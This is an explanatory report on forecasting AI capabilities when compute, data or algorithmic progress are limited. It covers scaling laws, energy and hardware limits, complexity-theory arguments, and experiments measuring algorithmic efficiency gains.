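# Forecasting what AI systems can achieve with limited compute, data and algorithmic progress

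## The question and the quantities it uses

AI systems improve when developers give them more computing power, more or better data, and better algorithms. All three have advanced together for more than a decade. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that compute for the largest training runs grew about 4× a year over the last decade. The report splits the problem of forecasting AI into two questions: how much compute will be available at a given time, and what capabilities that compute will yield. Forecasting under limits addresses the second question when the growth does not last. Chips, electricity or money may run short, governments may impose caps, and some developers have never had much compute.

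The question is what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 if compute, data and algorithms follow a stated path until then. Without that condition, a forecast would require guesses about chip factories, power supply and regulation as well as about machine learning. With it, two people who disagree about whether governments will cap compute can still agree on the answer. However, a conditional forecast is hard to check, because the path it assumes may never come about. "What AI systems can do" can mean performance on particular tasks, so the question does not depend on a definition of general intelligence, which researchers disagree about.

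### Three kinds of bound

Under a *fixed budget*, compute stays constant while research on algorithms continues. It matters exactly what is fixed, because a cap on the size of any single training run still lets a developer buy more chips for experiments, whereas a halt in chip production freezes the compute available for both training runs and experiments. Data can also be the fixed quantity, if developers run out of useful text before they run out of chips.

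Under *slower growth*, compute still rises, but more slowly than before, for example at 2× a year instead of 4×. The question is then mostly how many years later a given capability arrives.

A *physical ceiling* is a limit that follows from the laws of nature, for example from the minimum energy that certain kinds of computation require. No amount of money or research can ever raise it, but it doesn't determine how close anyone will get to it.

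A fixed compute budget and slower compute growth both restrict an input, but neither alone sets a maximum on capability, because better algorithms can get more out of the same compute. AI could therefore keep improving even if compute stopped growing.

### Compute and what developers spend it on

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train, test or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is used to produce one model, and inference compute is used to run that model afterwards, including to generate text while reasoning towards an answer.

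Experimental compute is the compute a developer uses to test ideas, rather than for the final training run. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. A developer with little experimental compute may not find out which ideas fail at large scale.

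### Pretraining, post-training and measures of capability

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better. A model with a loss of 1.92 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens (e^1.92 ≈ 6.8). This number of equally likely choices is called the perplexity, and some developers report the loss as log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of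 that number.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a reason to care about such a narrow quantity. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence this process creates. Loss figures are comparable only when they come from the same test text. OpenAI's figures come from its private codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss on that text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

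Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reinforce what succeeds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that post-training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Leaving out post-training is a serious omission. For example, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

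Forecasters who want to include the effects of post-training need a measure of what the finished system can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

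The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using a method from educational testing. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by Epoch AI, sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026.

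### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates pretraining loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L = L0 + P/N^a + Q/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L0 is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. P/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and Q/D^b is the loss added by finite training data. Together these two terms are the reducible part of the loss. P, Q, a, b and L0 are constants that the researchers estimate from their training runs.

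Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. The best split is where a·P/N^a equals b·Q/D^b, because shifting a little compute from one to the other then no longer helps. As the budget grows, the two penalties stay in constant proportion and both shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at about 0.34 and b at about 0.28, so the combined exponent is about 0.154. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute.

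Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute. The "Chinchilla" formula has been a standard reference ever since, but its 2022 coefficients have been superseded. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 and a floor of 1.82, compared with 0.339, 0.285 and 1.69 in the original fit. The original team confirmed that its optimization had stopped too early.

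The formula also covers the case where data is the scarce input. If a developer could enlarge Chinchilla without limit but had no more text to train it on, only the data penalty would remain. With the 2022 coefficients, reducible loss would fall from 0.23 to about 0.14; with the revised ones, it would fall by about half. Neither figure is very reliable, because the formula is least accurate when model size and data are far out of balance. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced the error to the assumption that the two penalties add up. They raised the sum of the penalties to a further fitted power, so that model size and data interact. On their own grid of training runs, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for models that were larger, and trained on more data, than any in the fit. On an older grid, the improvement for such models was slight, but it was clear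 when only one of the two inputs went beyond the fitted range.

### Counting better algorithms as extra compute

Algorithmic progress is the decline over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By convention it includes better data as well as better methods, so the name is somewhat misleading. Researchers compare very different kinds of improvement by converting each into the amount of compute it replaces.

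*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses the benefit of an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. Researchers measure how well a model trained with compute C performs with the improvement, then estimate the compute C′ with which the same kind of model would have performed as well without it. The gain is the ratio C′/C. One of the paper's cases is Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks although GPT-3 had used some 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks is more than 20.

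The number depends heavily on the test. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, showed a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. A gain can also require more inference compute. Generating 100 candidate solutions to a math problem and letting a second model pick the best was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but running the system took about 200 times as much compute.

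*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also treats the gain as a function of compute, not as a single multiplier, because some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help large training runs more than small ones. It therefore matters which way a study measures progress, a point raised in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. One way is to measure how much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match what those of 2024 achieve. The other is to measure how much less compute the algorithms of 2024 need to match what those of 2020 achieved. A forecast for a frozen budget needs the first number, because it concerns how far new algorithms will get with today's compute. Several historical studies measured the second, by tracking how much less compute developers needed to reproduce an old result.

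Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress since a reference date. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for more compute per dollar, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Distillation, the training of a small model on a larger model's outputs, is a known problem for this measure. It greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but, as Epoch AI points out, does not let a developer reach higher capabilities with the compute that went into the larger model.

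### A frozen budget, worked through

Suppose algorithms improve 3× a year for four years, a round figure within a wide range of published estimates. If compute stays fixed, effective compute grows by 3^4, or 81×. If compute also grows 4× a year, it contributes another factor of 4^4, or 256, and effective compute grows about 20,700×. Substituting 81 or 20,700 for C in the scaling law gives the share of the reducible loss that remains in each case. The table adds a case of slower growth and repeats the calculation with the revised exponents.

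| Training compute | Growth in effective compute | Reducible loss left (a = 0.34, b = 0.28) | Reducible loss left (exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 81× | 51% | 46% |
| Grows 2× a year | 1,296× | 33% | 28% |
| Grows 4× a year | about 20,700× | 22% | 17% |

On these assumptions, algorithmic progress alone removes about half of the reducible loss, and growing compute removes more than half of what is left. Reaching the effective compute that takes four years with 4× compute growth would take about five and a half years with 2× growth and about nine years with no growth.

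The differences in loss look small in absolute terms. For a model with Chinchilla's training budget, the 2022 formula gives a loss of about 1.92, of which only 0.22 is reducible. Four years later the loss would be about 1.81 with compute frozen and 1.74 with compute growing 4× a year. The formula does not determine how much that gap of 0.07 matters for the tasks a system can do. The fast-growth case also requires more data. Compute grows 256-fold over those four years, which calls for roughly 15 to 21 times as many training tokens if developers keep model size and data in the best proportion.

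The percentages are less certain than they look. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for scaling laws that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these laws far beyond the data, the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but in a synthetic example even two nearly optimal fits differed by a factor of 75. By comparison, the frozen and fast-growing cases in the table differ by a factor of only 256.

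A more basic problem is that the example assumes algorithms improve equally fast in every row, which is disputed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress they could account for to two innovations that helped more as training runs got larger. But Epoch AI observes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If algorithmic progress does depend on growing compute, then 81× is too high for the frozen case, and the gap between the first and last rows is wider than the table shows.

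## What physics and complexity theory can rule out

Physics sets a minimum energy for certain computations, and complexity theory identifies problems that no known method can solve in a practical number of steps. The known physical limits are too far from today's AI systems to give forecasters a useful ceiling, and the best-known complexity result concerns a much harder problem than the one AI developers face.

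### The energy of an operation

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, the Landauer bound, is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules at 300 kelvin (roughly room temperature). Ordinary chips erase bits constantly, for example when an AND gate outputs 0 and its inputs can't be recovered from that output. The only way around the bound, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), is reversible computation, in which the inputs can always be reconstructed from the outputs. This requires circuits that recover their energy, whereas mainstream chips lose it as heat.

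*Deterministic Retrieval at Scale* (2026) puts current hardware about ten billion times above the bound, but the ratio depends heavily on what one counts. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used to train AI, spends about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a 16-bit operation. That is 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, but one multiplication erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that a highly efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. A 16-bit operation needs about 16 times as many. If every switch erased one bit, the H100 would be between 5,000 and 500,000 times above the bound.

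Chips of the present type cannot close that whole gap, because their transistors need extra energy to hold a bit reliably and their wires have to be charged. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a lower ceiling for current chip technology. They modelled the energy of one operation as

E = Q·N + c·d·N·V^2

Q is the energy of one transistor switch, N is the number of switches, and about one wire is charged per switch. The wires have capacitance c per unit of length and average length d, and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues drew each quantity many times from a range of plausible values. Their central estimate was that the best possible chip would be about 200 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, or roughly 40 to 1,000 times. The estimate leaves out reversible logic, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory, so chips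 built on a different technology could exceed it.

With electricity use fixed, a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would allow 200 times as much compute, which under the scaling law removes between 56% and 61% of the reducible loss, depending on whose exponents one uses. Training compute growing 4× a year increases 200-fold in less than four years. GPU energy efficiency has doubled only about every 2.7 years, and at that rate would take about 21 years to do the same. Developers who want compute to grow faster than efficiency have to buy more chips and power, so the 200-fold ceiling is unlikely to be what stops them before 2030. Ho and colleagues also calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, against $30,000 for the chip, so energy would become the main limit on cheap computing only if chips became much cheaper.

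### Moving data

Arithmetic takes much less energy than fetching the numbers from memory. Lee and Bruck (2026) collected published measurements of both in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*. On a chip made with 7-nanometre technology, one 32-bit operation takes 1.31 picojoules. Fetching 64 bits takes 250 to 450 picojoules from high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips, and about 1,300 from ordinary memory. The gap has also grown, because arithmetic became about three times as efficient between the 45- and 7-nanometre generations while the energy needed to read ordinary memory did not fall. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats running large language models efficiently as mainly a problem of moving data.

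The more often a processor reuses the data it fetches from memory, the less energy fetching adds to each operation. *RPU* (2026) cites a figure of 3.44 picojoules per bit for a recent version of high-bandwidth memory, so fetching one 16-bit parameter takes about 55 picojoules. An H100 could perform nearly 80 operations with that energy. In training, a chip can apply the same parameter to thousands of tokens at once, which spreads the energy of each fetch over many operations. When a model writes text for a single user, it performs only about two operations with each parameter per token, so fetching uses most of the energy. Providers can reduce the fetching energy per token by processing many users' requests together.

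Moving a bit, unlike erasing one, has no known fixed minimum energy. The energy needed depends on the wires, the voltage and above all the distance, which engineers can shorten. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that sending data across the Cerebras CS-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, used up to 74,433 times less energy per byte than on an H100 system. The advantage depends on the model fitting on a single wafer. Putting processors inside memory chips has had more mixed results. Lee and Bruck cite a manufacturer's claim of a 20-fold gain in power efficiency, but independent tests of the same hardware found energy savings of 11–20% on some database operations and a 58% increase in energy use on others.

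Lee, who works for the memory manufacturer SK Hynix, and Bruck warn that physics, rather than algorithms, may limit the growth of AI. But better designs can improve on the figures in their paper, so those figures are not physical limits. They also cite the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, compared with 700 for one H100 chip. Brains and chips work too differently for an exact comparison of efficiency, but the brain shows that human-level thinking on very little power is physically possible.

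### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued for a much nearer limit in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He is known for methods that let models run at low numerical precision. He also objects to the concept of AGI (artificial general intelligence) itself, but his hardware argument does not depend on that objection.

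Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance, so memory becomes more demanding relative to arithmetic with each generation. A manufacturer could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip than its memory could supply with data. Dettmers thinks GPUs reached their best performance relative to cost around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that manufacturers can add only once, such as specialized matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, and the moves to 16-, 8- and finally 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

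Steady improvement in AI requires exponentially growing resources, which agrees with the scaling law. Dettmers argues that exponentially better GPUs offset that growth for years, so developers got steady progress for roughly steady increases in spending. Without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially. He concluded that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained.

Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on GPUs) at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later, and Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarizes his answer. He argued that state-of-the-art training runs often used about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, that inference often used less than 10%, and that training with 4-bit numbers would allow further gains. Fu also argued that existing models were a lagging indicator. Developers had trained them on older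 hardware, so they did not yet show what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs could produce.

These points show that there was room for improvement, but only a limited amount. Raising utilization from 20% to 100%, which is not realistic, would give five times as much useful compute. At 4× a year, compute grows that much in about 14 months. The gain in inference could be larger. Some of the capacity is also idle because processors are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes.

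Almost a year later, his claim that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully looks too strong. NVIDIA rates the peak speed of its Rubin chips at 3.5 times that of the previous generation, Blackwell, for 4-bit training and 5 times for 4-bit inference. Measured results have improved too. Systems with 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs completed a standard pretraining benchmark 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as in an earlier 8-bit entry. On matrix multiplication, the main operation in language models, NVIDIA measured Blackwell Ultra at 7 times the speed of the H100's generation.

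However, much of that gain came from lower precision, the last item on Dettmers's list of one-time features. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4-bit numbers now work for both training and inference at close to 16-bit accuracy. A 4-bit number has at most 16 possible values, and halving the precision again, to 2 bits, would leave four. NVIDIA's speed figures also exclude price, so they do not refute the claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018.

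Dettmers's two-year window for scaling runs until the end of 2027, so that part of his forecast is still open. He had also suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress, but no plateau followed, and pretraining loss on OpenAI's code fell much faster in 2026 than before. That improvement is compatible with his view of hardware if it came from better algorithms or data. He thought that small companies might build the best model by innovating "beyond scale". Even if he is right about GPUs, his argument implies a limit on how fast compute can grow affordably, not on what developers can achieve with it. Slow construction of chip factories could limit compute in the same way.

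### A proof about learning human behaviour

Some arguments for a limit on AI come from mathematics instead of physics. Guerzhoy (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a task is impossible to compute, that computing it takes too many steps, and that learning it would require too much data. The most ambitious recent argument is about the number of steps. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the steps needed grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, n. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps needs a million, whereas one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

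van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program, no larger than a given size, that satisfies

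Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a human might show in s. The program only has to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The engineer needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

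The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits with one further bit. The task is to tell which of two cases holds, given a promise that one does. Either a small, fast program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class that includes many problems with no known fast method.

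Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method that always worked. She could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat this enough times to rule out bad luck. If any program beat chance, the perfect predictor would have to exist. This procedure would give her a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. Nearly all experts believe that no such solution exists, though nobody has proved it.

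van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions from this. They hold that any AI built in the next few decades will differ from humans in an exponentially large number of situations, however impressive it looks, and that the same applies to single abilities such as language or perception. Because they gave the engineer better conditions than any real one has, they regard the theorem as a lower bound on the real difficulty.

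Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof changes the problem partway through. The informal description concerns examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on examples from any source a computer can sample quickly, including sources unrelated to people. Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules, for example, and the images people look at have regularities that random pixels lack. A method could use this structure to learn human behaviour well and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

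Guerzhoy also points out that nothing in the mathematics is specific to humans. One could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and "prove" that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do so years ago. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The theorem is therefore not a lower bound on the real problem either. The imaginary engineer has perfect data, but she must also handle sources of data that no real engineer faces.

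One possible repair is to argue that humans can carry out arbitrary algorithms, some of which, such as encryption, are impossible to learn from their outputs. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such work, and that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. The training data might also already contain the code for the algorithm. He claims that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, but does not claim to have shown that it is learnable.

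His objection is convincing. Even if it were wrong, the theorem would be of limited use to forecasters, because it concerns how closely a system resembles a human, not how well it performs. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without choosing the moves a human would.

### Worst cases and useful performance

Even a valid proof of NP-hardness is weak evidence that a problem is hard in practice. It means that no method is fast on every input, assuming the usual conjecture that P ≠ NP, but the hard inputs may be rare or never arise. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a fast method always works if every clause of the formula contains only two terms. A formula can therefore be an instance of SAT and still be easy to solve.

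Complexity results also describe how running time grows as inputs get larger. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes this point and concludes that complexity theory is of no practical use for setting bounds on AI. That goes somewhat too far, since nobody should forecast that AI will quickly find the best solution to every large scheduling problem. But a delivery company does not need the shortest possible route, because a route within a few percent of it saves nearly as much fuel, and ordinary software finds such routes every day.

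The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues already requires very little accuracy, so settling for approximate answers does not by itself get around it. The result depends on the range of data the method has to handle. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) describes an extreme version of the same effect, in which every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged equally over all possible relationships between inputs and outputs. Learning works because some of these relationships are more common in the world than others, and algorithms can have built-in assumptions that suit the common ones.

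Many supposed limits in complexity theory are also conjectures, and decades of failure to find a faster algorithm do not prove that none exists.

### The best program for a given machine

Energy bounds and hardness theorems both leave open how well a computer of a given size could perform on the tasks people care about. Russell and Subramanian (1995) put that question in exact form in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They were dissatisfied with the usual ideal in AI theory, an agent that always takes the best action, because no real machine has time to work out what that action is. They asked instead for the best program that a particular machine can run. In simplified notation:

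p* = argmax S(p, M, E), over all programs p that fit on machine M

E is the set of environments the program will face, and S is the average score it earns there, accounting for the time it spends computing. The program p* is bounded-optimal. One example is an automated mail sorter. If letters arrive quickly, a slow program that reads addresses accurately may earn a lower score than a fast but less accurate one, and the best program depends on the speed of the machine.

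This is the fixed-budget question from the first section taken to its limit, where M stays the same and researchers have unlimited time to improve p. Russell and Subramanian could construct optimal programs for simple machines. The definition gives no numbers for real systems, because forecasters would first have to specify E and a way of scoring everything an AI system might do, and then find the program with the highest score. A one-gigabyte program has 8 billion bits, so there are 2^8,000,000,000 candidates. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post that treats AI design as a search of this kind, conjectures that the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the program, but adds that designers may not need the very best one.

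The best possible program for a given machine is at least as good as any existing system that runs on it. Nobody has a useful estimate of how much better it could be, and even if forecasters knew the exact figure, they could not tell from it how many years researchers would need to reach that limit. Forecasters have to estimate the pace of progress from training experiments and the record of past improvements.

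## Training experiments with fixed compute or fixed data

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train models with old and new algorithms and compare how much compute each needs for the same result. Researchers can also hold compute fixed and vary the data, or hold data fixed and see how far extra compute makes up for having too little of it. The main weakness of these experiments is that they are small, because few researchers outside the leading AI companies can afford large training runs. Forecasters therefore have to extrapolate the results over several orders of magnitude.

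### Removing improvements one at a time

In a November 2025 paper, since revised, Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern model with 3.6 million parameters. It was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier token in the passage. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. That is a poor loss, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens.

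Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87×, came from normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Modern models do this before each layer instead of after it, as older models did. A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67×, and a better way of encoding the order of the tokens gave 1.44×. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made less than 5% difference.

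The improvements together also raised efficiency by less than their separate gains would predict. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer by putting four components back to the versions typical of 2017. The four separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro one. They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Here the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. They explain the gap by arguing that the parts of a model suit one another, so an old part does more damage in a modern model than it did in the model it came from.

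The exact figures depend on the method. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, they got 2.7× for the four components and 5.9× for the whole change from the LSTM. Both are still below the products, so forecasts that multiply published gains will probably overestimate progress.

### Improvements that help large runs more

Gains this small cannot account for the best-known historical estimate, a total improvement of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues added other researchers' figures for better data and for techniques they had not tested themselves, but the total for small models was still less than 100×. So they checked whether some improvements help more in larger runs.

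They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. Then they fitted a curve to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

R = A·C^(−α)

R is the reducible loss, which here means the loss minus 1.9, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. (Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, so exponents are best compared within one study.)

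A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows. According to these fits, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with a modern Transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. The compute-equivalent gain follows from setting the two reducible losses equal. If a Transformer trained with compute C does as well as an LSTM trained with compute C′, then

G(C) = C′/C = k·C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k·C^0.39

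where k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. With equal exponents the power of C would be zero, and the gain would be the same at every size. The measured gains fit this pattern, rising from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. The modern and Retro Transformers, by contrast, have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components help small and large runs about equally.

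The second scale-dependent improvement was a better way of dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used their scaling law to recommend putting most additional compute into larger models. A developer who followed this advice with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula in which the gain from switching grows with compute, from about 1.8× at 10^21 FLOP to 3.4× at 10^22 and 7.3× at 10^23. These gains were calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and they assume that developers followed the 2020 advice.

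Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated the efficiency gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 352×, dividing compute better contributed 3.7×, and everything else contributed 2.6×, which multiply to about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the first two gains, which depend on the amount of compute, make up 88% of the total.

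The estimate extrapolates to a 2023 budget about 65,000 times larger than the largest Transformer run in the experiment, which used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of their paper gave 6,930×, about twice the present figure. The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the estimate. Researchers have spent years on scaling Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

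*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a model of about 165 million parameters based on GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5×, compared with 10 to 50× for improvements that need a lot of compute. One of the latter, multi-query attention, saves memory, so it brought little benefit when its inventors tested it on small models in 2019 but became valuable once models grew large enough for memory to run short. The study is weaker evidence for scale dependence than the curves of Gundlach and colleagues because it tested only one size of model and relied on published papers to decide which improvements need scale.

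A developer limited to small runs may also fail to recognize an important improvement. A comparison of LSTMs and Transformers at a loss of 5.3 would have shown a gain of 7.9×, with no sign of the gains in the hundreds that appear at larger scale. An improvement that helps only at large scale might look useless or even harmful in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress.

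### Progress compared with what?

Scale dependence also makes "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous, because the rate can depend on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. These models use only some of their parameters for each token and, on the estimate they adopt, need about half as much training compute as ordinary Transformers. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs widens with compute, but its efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers is always 2×, so that growth rate is zero.

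Rapid progress over an old baseline, such as the historical 22,000× figure, does not guarantee any progress over current models.

### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments leave out improvements in data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured improvements in both data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public dataset and a published model design, including its optimizer and other training settings. The designs range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from 2024–25. The datasets range from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to large, heavily filtered collections of text from the whole web. They then trained combinations of designs and datasets, such as an old design on new data, with up to 10^19 FLOP.

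Patel and Han could not use pretraining loss to compare the datasets, because a model does best on test text that resembles its training text. They instead used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, better data raised scores as much as 12.0× the compute would have, and better models as much as 3.7×. The two effects hardly depended on each other, as the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer therefore did not need a new model design to benefit from new data.

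If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. Better models alone account for 1.24× a year. Both rates are well below the 3× a year that Genewein and colleagues assume for algorithms.

Patel and Han give two reasons why the result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training text carefully. A large model has capacity to spare and may learn more from a bigger collection of worse text, especially since strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer would have to repeat it dozens of times. Leading developers also train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text per parameter to get smaller models that are cheaper to run, which makes the shortage of filtered text worse.

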